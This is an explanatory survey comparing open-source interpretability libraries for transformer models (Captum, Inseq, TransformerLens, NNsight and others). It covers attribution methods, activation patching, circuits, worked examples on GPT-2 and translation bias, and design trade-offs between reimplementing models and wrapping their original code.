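# Open-source interpretability libraries for transformer models: how they compare and what standardisation would require

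## What interpretability libraries do and the terms they use

Interpretability libraries are software packages that help users find out why a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, produced a particular output. The user loads a model, gives it some text and gets back information beyond the model's answer, such as a score for each word of the input, the numbers the model computed along the way, or a diagram of the parts of the model that produced the answer. Most of these packages are free, run in Python and do only some of these tasks. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who need several at once may have to translate one library's names for the parts of a model into another's, and convert its outputs before the next library can use them. This has led to interest in comparing the libraries and in a common standard for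 them.

### One sentence inside GPT-2

A common example in this field is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", and GPT-2 small also assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still use it because it is small and they know it well.

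GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, which means it predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The example has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers, each of which adds to it. The updated vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

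A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small). Each head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to and including that one, then compares the query with each key to get weights that add up to one. It also computes a value from each of those positions, sums the values in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the layer computes x′ = x + Attention(x) and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

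After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Mary" has the highest probability.

Every intermediate vector, at any layer and position, is an activation, and a program that runs the model can copy or overwrite it. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. If the analyst holds fixed the final normalisation step, which rescales this vector, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Direct logit attribution computes these terms.

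### Which tokens mattered

An attribution is a score for how much an input token or internal component contributed to an output. The crudest way to score a token is to delete it, run the model again, and subtract the new probability of the answer from the old one. If deleting "Mary" from the example doesn't change the probability, "Mary" gets a score of zero on this test. Attribution methods that alter the input are called perturbation-based.

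Gradient-based methods compute, without changing the text, how fast the logit of "Mary" would change if each number in each token's embedding moved slightly. This gives 768 scores per token, which are hard to interpret, so the library reduces them to one, a step called aggregation. It can take the length of the gradient vector, for example, or multiply the gradient by the embedding and sum the results. Some methods also need a baseline, a neutral input that represents the absence of the real one. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) warn in *Captum* that the quality of several popular methods depends on the choice of baseline, which they leave to the user.

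The user must also choose which quantity to explain. Much of what raises the logit of "Mary" probably also raises the logit of "John", because the sentence needs a recipient and has already named both people. A contrastive attribution therefore explains the difference between the two logits, so anything that raises both equally cancels out.

Attribution methods usually need 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which take seconds (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, *Interpreto*, 2025). Their results can be hard to trust, however. Ferrando and colleagues cite several studies in which attribution methods disagreed with one another, and Poché and colleagues caution that similar scores from two methods can mean different things.

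### What happens when an activation changes

To learn what the model did with the tokens, which token scores don't show, researchers intervene by changing an activation during a run and observing the output. The most common intervention is activation patching, which takes three runs.

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logits.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, for example one with other names in it, and save the activations.
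3. Run the clean sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the corrupted run, and measure how far the output moves.

Researchers can also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one to see whether a component restores the right answer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did the first version for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, on a batch of IOI sentences. They scored each run by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, and replaced the heads' outputs at the last token, one head at a time. Replacing L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), L9H6 and L10H0 lowered the score most. Wang and colleagues, who first mapped this behaviour in 2023, had called these heads name movers. On average they put 0.812, 0.742 and 0.460 of their attention on the indirect object, which is "Mary" in the example. Patching L10H7 and L11H10, which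 work against the correct answer, raised the score most.

Ablation, a related intervention, removes a component's contribution. The library sets the activation to zero, to its mean over many inputs, or to a value resampled from another input (in this last case ablation and patching are the same operation). When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced all three name movers with their means, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, although it should have fallen if the model needed them. So patching identifies these heads as the most influential, but ablation gives no sign that the model needs them. Self-repair, an effect described by Ferrando and colleagues in which later components sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, could reconcile the two results. These results don't establish whether self-repair happened here, but they do show that researchers must specify what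 replaces a component's activation before they can say whether the component matters.

### Features and circuits

Engineers built transformers out of units such as heads and neurons, but a model may not represent things in those units. Most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input, so interpretability researchers look for features instead. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means a property of the input that a person can recognise and that the model encodes as a direction in its activations. The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to represent an activation using a few features from a large learned set. To find which features were active on the example sentence, a user runs GPT-2 small on it, takes the activations at one layer and passes them through an SAE trained for that layer.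 Ferrando and colleagues reproduce a page about one such feature in GPT-2 small, a "name mover" feature, showing the tokens it makes more likely and the texts on which it is most active.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour. The IOI circuit includes the name movers and a group in earlier layers that Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John"). These are supposed to turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, so their effect should arrive through the name movers' queries, which determine where a head attends, and not through the values, which determine what it copies. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by patching only the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and the claimed connection held for two name movers out of three. Patching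 the queries cut the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted runs for L9H9 and by 22.8% for L10H0, but raised it by 4.9% for L9H6. Patching the values had no measurable effect.

The quality of a circuit, or any other explanation, depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes rather than how plausible it looks to people. The standard check for a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. The result can depend on the ablation method. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

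### Why the weights have to be open

Almost everything described so far needs the model's weights, the learned numbers in its matrices. Without them, nobody can save or overwrite an activation, compute a gradient or train an SAE. Companies that sell access to closed models through an API (a programming interface on the company's servers) return text and sometimes probabilities. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that they do not provide activations or gradients. People outside the company can still use token deletion if the API reports output probabilities, because that method only compares outputs.

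Large models are hard to run even when their weights are open. A model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. They suspect that engineering obstacles are part of the reason, since better open models were available by then. The survey stops in 2024, so the share may have changed. Their remedy is a shared service that holds large open models in memory and runs users' experiments on them remotely.

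### PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers

The libraries are built on two larger pieces of software. One is PyTorch, a general framework for neural networks, which builds a model out of nested modules. A layer is a module that contains an attention block, which in turn contains individual matrices. PyTorch computes gradients automatically and lets a user attach a hook to any module. A hook is a function that reads or replaces the activation passing through that point. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the" and use a hook in layer 16 to set three neurons to 10. This changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code in plain PyTorch.

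A researcher can do without an interpretability library if an experiment uses only one model. Working with several models is harder because most model code comes from Hugging Face's *Transformers* package, in which component names differ between architectures. For example, Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, notes that the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. Code can also fail on the same model after an update. From version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers returned a bare tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

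Transformer models use different names for their internal components, and interpretability libraries handle this in two ways. Some reimplement each model with uniform names, which takes new work for every architecture and risks the copy differing from the original. Others run Hugging Face's own code and attach hooks to it. This preserves the original computation, but the names still differ between models unless someone writes a mapping to uniform ones.

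### How the libraries appeared

- **2020:** Facebook AI published Captum, which brought gradient and perturbation attribution to any PyTorch model.
- **2021:** Early research on transformer circuits still relied on hand-written PyTorch hooks.
- **2022:** TransformerLens, by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, offered rewritten models with uniform names and hooks at every step.
- **2023:** Inseq provided attribution for generated text, Ferret compared attribution methods on transformers, and the Neuronpedia website let people browse features.
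- **2024:** NNsight and pyvene opened PyTorch models in general to interventions, while SAELens supplied tools for training sparse autoencoders.
- **November 2025:** nnterp put one set of names on top of NNsight, for 16 or more families of models.
- **December 2025:** Interpreto joined attribution and learned concepts in one package.
- **April 2026:** TransformerLens 3.0 gave up rewriting models as its main route and wrapped Hugging Face's code for 48 architectures, a change that Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, its maintainer, calls the project's biggest release.
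- **July 2026:** CircuitKIT, whose licence makes the source available without being a standard open-source one, connected the finding, testing and use of circuits.
- **August 2026:** Murano chained operations from several existing libraries into a single pipeline.

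## Attribution libraries built on Captum

Several attribution libraries call Captum's code instead of implementing attribution methods themselves. Captum handles models of images and audio as well as text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave every method the same interface, so a user can switch from one to another with little new code. Most methods can score a model's inputs, the neurons in one of its layers, or the effect of the inputs on a single neuron. In December 2023 Captum gained tools for models that generate text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes these tools.

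Every method starts from a function f that reduces the model's output to one number. For the sentence about Mary and John, f could be the logit or the probability of "Mary". The methods differ in how they divide this number among the inputs.

### Integrated Gradients

A plain gradient measures how f responds to a tiny change in the input, which can be misleading. If a model is already almost certain of its answer, the probability barely moves when an embedding changes slightly. Every token then gets a score near zero, including the tokens that made the answer so probable. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting at a baseline b, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and averaging the gradients along the way. The score for input number i is:

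φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

α is the fraction of the distance along the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient along this line, and multiplying it by xᵢ − bᵢ gives the contribution of xᵢ.

For example, let f multiply two numbers, f = x₁ × x₂, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying this by 2, the change in x₁, gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ averages 1, and multiplying it by 3 gives x₂ a score of 3. The scores add up to 6, which is the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Multiplying each input by the plain gradient at (2, 3) instead gives scores of 6 and 6, which add up to twice the actual change.

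Captum approximates this integral, which nobody can solve exactly for a transformer, by taking a weighted average of the gradient at a limited number of points. It uses 50 points by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, and places them by the Gauss-Legendre rule, a standard method of numerical integration. Each point needs one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient), so explaining one prediction takes 50 of each. That is well above the 5 to 20 gradient computations that Poché and colleagues give as typical.

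Completeness also lets users check how well Captum approximated the integral. On request, Captum returns a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in f. Captum's PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, recommends using more steps if this gap is large. Even when the gap is small, the scores can be unfaithful or rest on a poor baseline.

The default baseline is zero, which for an image is a black picture. Text tokens are discrete, so Captum can't take gradients with respect to them. Its Layer Integrated Gradients variant instead treats the output of the embedding layer as the input. The zero baseline is then a vector of zeros for each token, which generally isn't the embedding of any word. The points between the baseline and the input aren't word embeddings either, so the method averages gradients over inputs that did not occur in training.

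### From embedding scores to token scores

On the fourteen-token example sentence, Integrated Gradients gives GPT-2 small 14 × 768 = 10,752 scores. The library has to aggregate them into one per token, and the choice of rule can change which token looks most important. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers each, and that two tokens received these scores:

| Token | Embedding scores | Sum | L2 norm |
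|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −4 | −1 | 5 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The L2 norm is the length of the vector. It is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for A and √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 for B. If the library sums the scores, B matters more and A slightly lowers the output. If it uses the norm, A is more than three times as important as B. The model, the attribution method and the baseline are the same in both cases.

The sum keeps the sign and preserves completeness, since −1 + 2 equals the total of the four original scores. But positive and negative scores cancel, so a token with strong opposing effects can look unimportant. The norm avoids cancellation, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. It also doesn't preserve completeness, since the norms here add up to 6.41, which is not the change in f. Anyone who publishes token scores therefore needs to state the aggregation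 rule along with the method.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Perturbation methods avoid the embedding problem because they only compare outputs. Feature ablation, the simplest in Captum, works like deleting a token, except that a baseline value takes the feature's place:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Occlusion does this with a window that slides along the input. Using a window one token wide is the same as ablating the tokens one at a time. A text of d tokens then takes d + 1 forward passes, one for the original and one for each altered copy, so the example sentence takes 15. A window three tokens wide that moves one token at a time has twelve positions in that sentence, which makes 13 passes.

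Ablation, which removes one feature at a time, can miss features that duplicate each other. A Captum tutorial gives the example of a model that predicts golf as a hobby if a person is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, Florida. If Dave is a lawyer in Palm Coast, removing either fact leaves the prediction unchanged, so ablation gives both a score of zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by starting from the baseline and adding the features one by one, in every possible order. A feature's score is its average effect at the moment of being added. In Dave's case, whichever fact comes first raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each fact comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a score of ½. The general formula is:

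φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(x with S and i) − f(x with S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. For each set in the brackets, the features outside it stay at their baselines. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Like Integrated Gradients attributions, Shapley values add up to the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline.

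Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features takes 2ᵈ forward passes, one for each subset of the features. Shapley value sampling instead averages over randomly drawn orders of the features, each of which takes about d passes. The estimate has no systematic error, but it is noisy with few orders, and two runs can differ if they draw different ones.

| Method | Passes for d tokens | Passes for 14 tokens | Needs gradients |
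|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | d + 1 | 15 | No |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 25d + 1 | 351 | No |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ | 16,384 | No |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 50 forward, 50 backward | Yes |

Captum can put several altered inputs into one batch, so running time may grow more slowly than these counts. Integrated Gradients also takes longer on longer texts because each pass is slower, but the number of passes stays at 50, which makes it attractive for long prompts.

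Captum's other two main perturbation methods are LIME and Kernel SHAP. LIME runs the model on many random variations of the input and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one whose coefficients are the scores. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with settings that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The compute required depends on how many variations the user chooses to run.

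### The LLMAttribution class

Captum's original methods expect tensors as input and one number as output, but language model users have a prompt and a reply. The LLMAttribution class converts between the two. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation, it works with feature ablation, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The user supplies the prompt and can also supply the reply to explain. Without a supplied reply, the model generates up to 25 tokens, taking the most probable token each time.

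By default, f is the log-probability of the reply. For a prompt x and a reply of tokens y₁ to yₘ, this is a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so ablation and Shapley scores for the whole reply are the sums of the scores for its tokens. The user can choose plain probability instead, but then the scores no longer add up this way, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

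In the Captum tutorial, the prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", which has 18 tokens. The reply, about playing guitar, hiking and family, has 15. Feature ablation returns 18 scores for the whole reply, plus a 15-by-18 table that scores each prompt token for each reply token. LIME and Kernel SHAP return only the scores for the whole reply, so they can't show which part of the prompt led to "hiking". This is probably because they fit one linear model to one number per run, and would need a separate fit for every reply token.

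A second class, LLMGradientAttribution, does the same for gradient-based methods. According to the tutorial, it supports only Layer Integrated Gradients. On Dave's prompt, this method gives the highest score to the word "lives", whereas most people would probably have picked "Palm Coast" or "lawyer". The score may still be right, since a model can depend on words that people consider unimportant, but it doesn't explain much.

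Scoring single tokens often makes little sense. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Palm" into two pieces, and deleting one of them leaves an invalid city name. Captum's perturbation methods accept a template in which the user marks features such as the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. By default, Captum replaces each feature with an empty string, but deleting "Dave" leaves a sentence without a subject. Miglani and colleagues recommend realistic substitutes, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". The user can also supply a list of substitutes to sample from, and can group features so that "FL" changes to "WA" whenever the city changes to Seattle.

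Miglani and colleagues applied Shapley sampling to a similar prompt and the reply "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" scored 1.081 for golf and −0.876 for hiking, and "lawyer" scored 0.758 for golf. The name "Dave" scored 0.466 for golf and −0.452 for cooking, which they describe as a potentially biased association. The scores must be changes in log probability, not in probability as they state, because a probability can't change by more than 1. A score of 1.081 therefore means that "Palm Coast" multiplies the probability of golf by about 2.9, averaged over the orders. One prompt is little evidence of how the model treats names or cities in general.

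A second experiment used whole sentences as features. The prompt gave a model four labelled example reviews, then asked whether a favourable film review was positive or negative. All four examples lowered the score of the right answer, "Positive". The largest drop, −0.275, came from the only example labelled positive. People include such examples to help the model, so a result like this would be hard to find without an attribution tool.

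### Transformers Interpret, ferret and Ecco

Captum leaves much of the work of handling a Hugging Face model to the user, and other libraries have taken this on. Transformers Interpret, by Charles Pierse, is for classifiers, such as a model that labels a review as positive or negative. A classifier makes one prediction for the whole text, so the library gives each token one score, and it can display the scores in a notebook or save them as a web page. Its PyPI page advertises explanations in two lines of code. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of transformers-interpret*, a later version added support for image classifiers.

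Giuseppe Attanasio and colleagues published ferret in 2022 to help people choose between attribution methods. It runs several methods on the same classifier and adds faithfulness metrics, which Transformers Interpret lacks. Poché and colleagues list it as supporting classification but not generation.

Ecco, which Jay Alammar published in 2021, offers token scores and interactive views of a language model's internals. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) compare it with their own library. They consider Ecco better for examining a model's internals closely, and Inseq better for measurements repeated over many examples. Miglani and colleagues confirm that both libraries use Captum's attribution methods, and add that both focus on gradients. Captum's own language model tools focus more on perturbation.

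Not all of these libraries have kept up with changes in PyTorch and Transformers. Captum, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues introduced, is still active and reached version 0.9.0 on 17 April 2026, but its developers retired its visual interface, Captum Insights, after version 0.8.0. The *inseq* page on piwheels, a package index for Raspberry Pi computers, dates Inseq 0.7.1 to 6 March 2026 and lists Captum as a requirement.

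Transformers Interpret looks abandoned. The last release on its piwheels page is from April 2023, and in February 2026 ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, showed no new code for more than two years. It may still work with old versions of Transformers, but it is probably a poor choice for new projects. It is unclear whether ferret and Ecco still have active maintainers.

### Inseq and generated text

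Inseq is for models that generate text, including translation models. These models make a separate prediction for each output token, and a prompt token can matter for only one of those predictions. Inseq's attribution scores therefore form a matrix, where entry Aᵢⱼ is the importance of token i for predicting output token j.

Each output token also becomes an input for later predictions, so the fifteenth depends on the fourteen before it as well as on the prompt. An 18-token prompt and a 15-token reply have 18 × 15 = 270 scores from prompt to reply, and another 0 + 1 + … + 14 = 105 from earlier reply tokens to later ones. Captum's LLMAttribution returns the first group, and Inseq can return both. Sarti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" to a question and then produces an end-of-text marker. The "yes" helps predict the marker, which the scores for the question alone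 would miss.

**Constrained decoding.** Inseq normally lets the model write its output and then attributes it token by token. The user can instead supply the output, and Inseq computes the scores for each token of that text, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Users can therefore study an answer the model didn't give, or compare two answers that differ in one word. Sarti and colleagues warn that the results have limits if the supplied text is very different from what the model would write. The scores then describe a situation the model would hardly ever reach by itself.

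**Contrastive targets.** Inseq can attribute any quantity that the user can compute from the model's output at each step, such as a token's probability or the output's entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty). A built-in option is the difference between two tokens' probabilities, which shows why the model preferred "Mary" to "John". Sarti and colleagues used this option to study where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) stores facts. For 1,000 statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they compared a right answer (Paris) with a wrong one (Rome), then multiplied the gradients at each layer by that layer's activations.

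The pattern closely matched one Kevin Meng and colleagues found in 2022 with activation patching, which requires many more runs. Sarti and colleagues say their method needs only one forward and one backward pass, although their published code repeats the calculation for each of the 48 layers. They acknowledge that the method only approximates what patching measures, since it never changes an activation to see what happens.

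**Chained aggregators.** Inseq lets the user chain aggregation steps. If the tokenizer splits "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation", one aggregator merges the scores of the two pieces, and a second reduces the merged word's embedding scores to a single number. The order of the steps can change the result. Suppose tokens A and B from the earlier example are two pieces of one word. Adding their scores gives (4, −3), which has a norm of 5. Taking the norms first and adding them gives 6.41. If both steps are sums, the order makes no difference.

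PairAggregator subtracts one matrix of scores from another. This resembles a contrastive target, but the subtraction comes after attribution instead of before it. Under the L2 norm the results can differ, because the length of a difference between two vectors isn't the difference between their lengths.

Users can also run Inseq from the command line and export its matrices as HTML.

### The Turkish pronoun study

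Sarti and colleagues tested these functions on gender bias in translation. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a model translating "O bir doktor" into English must use a pronoun without any information about the doctor's gender. The researchers put 49 occupations into this sentence and translated each version with a MarianMT model, a standard open translation model. It used "she" for only 5 occupations and never used a gender-neutral pronoun.

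They used US labour statistics to test whether the model's behaviour followed the actual numbers of men and women in each job. They ranked the occupations by various measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the number of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (1,176). A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation, and −1 reversed rankings.

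They did this in two ways. In the first, they took the model's own translation and compared the scores with how far each job is from an even split between men and women. In the second, they used constrained decoding to produce both a "She" and a "He" version, took the difference between their scores, and compared it with the percentage of women in the job. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level.

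| Measure | Model's own translation | Change from "She" to "He" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the English pronoun | 0.01 | −0.44* |
| Gradient, Turkish pronoun | −0.16 | 0.23* |
| Gradient, occupation | 0.25* | −0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, Turkish pronoun | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients, occupation | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Input × gradient, Turkish pronoun | −0.11 | 0.22* |
| Input × gradient, occupation | 0.22* | −0.01 |

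In the first column, two of the three methods gave the occupation higher scores when the job was more unbalanced. Sarti and colleagues take this as evidence that the model gives more weight to stereotyped occupations when it chooses a pronoun. But the effect is modest. Without ties, a τ of 0.25 means the two rankings agree on about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Integrated Gradients showed no significant relation, although Sarti and colleagues used enough steps to keep its convergence delta below 0.05.

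The strongest result is the rank correlation of −0.44: the more women work in a job, the less the model tends to favour "He" over "She". Ranking jobs by their share of women and by the model's preference for "He" gives opposite orders for about 72% of pairs. This is good evidence of bias, but it comes from comparing two output probabilities and needs no attribution method. The attribution scores were supposed to show which words are responsible, but the occupation is significant in the first column and the Turkish pronoun in the second.

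Aggregation may be part of the problem. All three methods used the L2 norm, so the scores show how strongly the occupation affected the pronoun but not whether it pushed towards "he" or "she", which matters most in a study of bias. Sarti and colleagues present the study only as a demonstration of what Inseq can do and advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk settings.

They also looked at another model's Dutch translation of an English sentence about a teacher who loses "her" job. The model translated "her" as "zijn" (his). For this pronoun, the English word "teacher" scored only 0.03, while the Dutch word "leraar" (male teacher), which the model had just written, scored 0.13. When they replaced "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and the pronoun with "haar" (her), the Dutch noun's score rose by 0.18. So the model's earlier word choice may have contributed to the mistake,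 which they could see only from the scores between output tokens.

### Interpreto and SHAP

Two other libraries do similar work without Captum. SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, dates from 2017, two years before Captum's first release. It estimates Shapley values for any kind of model, including text classifiers and text generators. Captum has its own versions of several SHAP methods.

Interpreto also appears to be independent of Captum. Poché and colleagues describe their own procedure, which creates altered versions of the input, runs the model or computes gradients, and aggregates the results. They list PyTorch, Transformers and NNsight among the software Interpreto needs, but not Captum. Four of its ten attribution methods use perturbation (Kernel SHAP, LIME, occlusion and Sobol, which measures how much of the variation in the output is due to each feature). The other six use gradients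 (Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, plain gradients, also called saliency, and three methods that combine the gradients from several noisy copies of the input).

Unlike Inseq, Interpreto also handles classifiers. In one example, a model labels the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, and LIME gives the highest score to "thrilled". For generated text, the user clicks on an output token to see its scores instead of reading the whole matrix.

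Interpreto's defaults differ from Captum's in two important ways. It scores whole words, because Poché and colleagues consider pieces of words hard to interpret, although users can switch to tokens or sentences. It also explains the logit, whereas Captum's LLMAttribution explains the log-probability. Poché and colleagues chose the logit because softmax makes each answer's probability depend on all the other answers.

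This second difference can change the scores. Suppose a word in the prompt raises the logit of every token by 1. Under ablation, Interpreto's default gives this word a score of 1 for "Mary". Captum's default gives it 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which the word doesn't change. Both scores are correct, since Interpreto's is for the logit and Captum's is for the log-probability. The disagreement disappears if the user explains the difference between "Mary" and "John", because the difference between two tokens' logits always equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

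## Libraries that read and change internal activations

Token scores don't show what happens between the input and the answer. To study that, researchers read and overwrite activations, which requires a way to specify each one. The first two major versions of TransformerLens rebuilt every model in one common form, so each activation had a fixed name. NNsight, pyvene, nnterp and TDHook run the model's original code and attach to it. TransformerLens also switched to the original code in April 2026, so rerunning an existing experiment can give different activation values.

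### Reimplementation in TransformerLens 1 and 2

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in its README that there was good open-source software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals. The interface of Garcon, a tool Anthropic built for its own researchers, inspired much of the library.

The core of versions 1 and 2 is HookedTransformer, a general transformer that the developers wrote themselves. When a user loads GPT-2 small, the library does the following:

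1. It downloads the trained weights from Hugging Face.
2. It renames and reshapes them to fit HookedTransformer.
3. It simplifies some of them in ways that should leave the model's predictions unchanged.
4. It runs the text through HookedTransformer's own code, which has a named hook point at each step of the computation.

The reshaping makes single heads easy to access. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code stores the query, key and value weights of all twelve heads in one matrix per layer. TransformerLens splits this matrix up, so a layer's query weights become a 12 × 768 × 64 array. Each head has its own query matrix, which turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into a query of 64 numbers. To examine L9H9, one of the name movers, the user takes entry 9 of layer 9's array.

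This design is most useful for studying attention heads in several models. The same hook name works in every supported model, and the user can read or change one head's queries, keys, values or attention weights separately. The user can also analyse the model's weights without any input text. For example, multiplying a head's value and output matrices shows what the head writes to the residual stream when it attends to a given token.

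A rewritten model may differ from the original, and adding models takes work. Larson calls this work the biggest problem with the old versions. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families at release, and users' requests for others kept accumulating. Dumas adds that a rewritten model can't use optimisations designed for a particular architecture.

### Wrapping the original code

PyTorch's hooks let a library access the activations of any PyTorch model without rewriting the model. Results therefore apply to the model that people actually use, and researchers can study a new architecture as soon as its code is available.

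Component names and output formats still differ between architectures, and ordinary hooks can only access a module's inputs and outputs. In GPT-2, for example, the attention weights between tokens exist only inside the attention module, so a hook on that module can't access them. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights.

NNsight can reach variables inside a module, and nnterp uses this to expose attention weights. The user first has to switch the model to a slower "eager" implementation that stores them. Dumas warns that this access may break if Hugging Face renames a variable, and it doesn't work for every model. In HookedTransformer, attention weights have their own hook point because its developers control the code.

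### Tracing in NNsight

NNsight lets the user write an experiment as ordinary Python inside a block that begins with `with model.trace(...)`. Setting three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which took six lines with plain PyTorch hooks, takes three lines in NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the block around deferred execution, which means that its lines don't run straight away:

1. NNsight records each operation in the block as part of an intervention graph, a diagram of which operation needs which values.
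2. Links called getters carry values from the model to the user's operations. Links called setters carry the results back into the model.
3. When the block ends, NNsight merges this graph with the model's own computation and runs them together.
4. The user receives only the values marked with `.save()`.

The merged graph can't contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use the output of layer 10 to change layer 3 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 3. The user would have to save the output of layer 10 in one run and insert it at layer 3 in another.

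Because NNsight records the experiment separately from the model, the user can save the graph as a JSON file, track its versions, or send it to another computer. But the activations don't exist yet while NNsight records the code, so some mistakes only appear later. NNsight can catch many of them early with PyTorch's FakeTensor system, which works out each tensor's shape and data type without computing its contents.

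The current interface hides more of this machinery. According to nnsight's PyPI page, the user's code and the model run alternately in version 0.8.4. When the code reads a layer's output, it receives the real tensor once the model reaches that layer. The user therefore has to write the steps in the order the model performs them.

The same page has a short example of a logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after a chosen layer. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the last layer of GPT-2 small gives "Paris". NNsight provides access to activations, and users write analysis methods like this one themselves.

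### Remote execution on NDIF

Adding `remote=True` to the trace sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built for large open models. According to their paper, NNsight converts the intervention graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF's server, which passes it to a copy of the model already in memory.

A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on one GPU, so NDIF splits the model's weights across many GPUs. Each GPU receives the full graph and runs it as part of the model's computation. NDIF then gathers the results, and the user's computer downloads the saved values.

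Running the intervention on the server that hosts the model reduces how much data has to travel. If a user wants the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" for a sentence, the server can do the subtraction and send back one number. Downloading the output of a single GPT-2 layer for the same sentence would require sending 10,752 numbers, and larger models have longer vectors and more layers. Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers' computers each hold part of a model, has to send activations back to the user for custom interventions.

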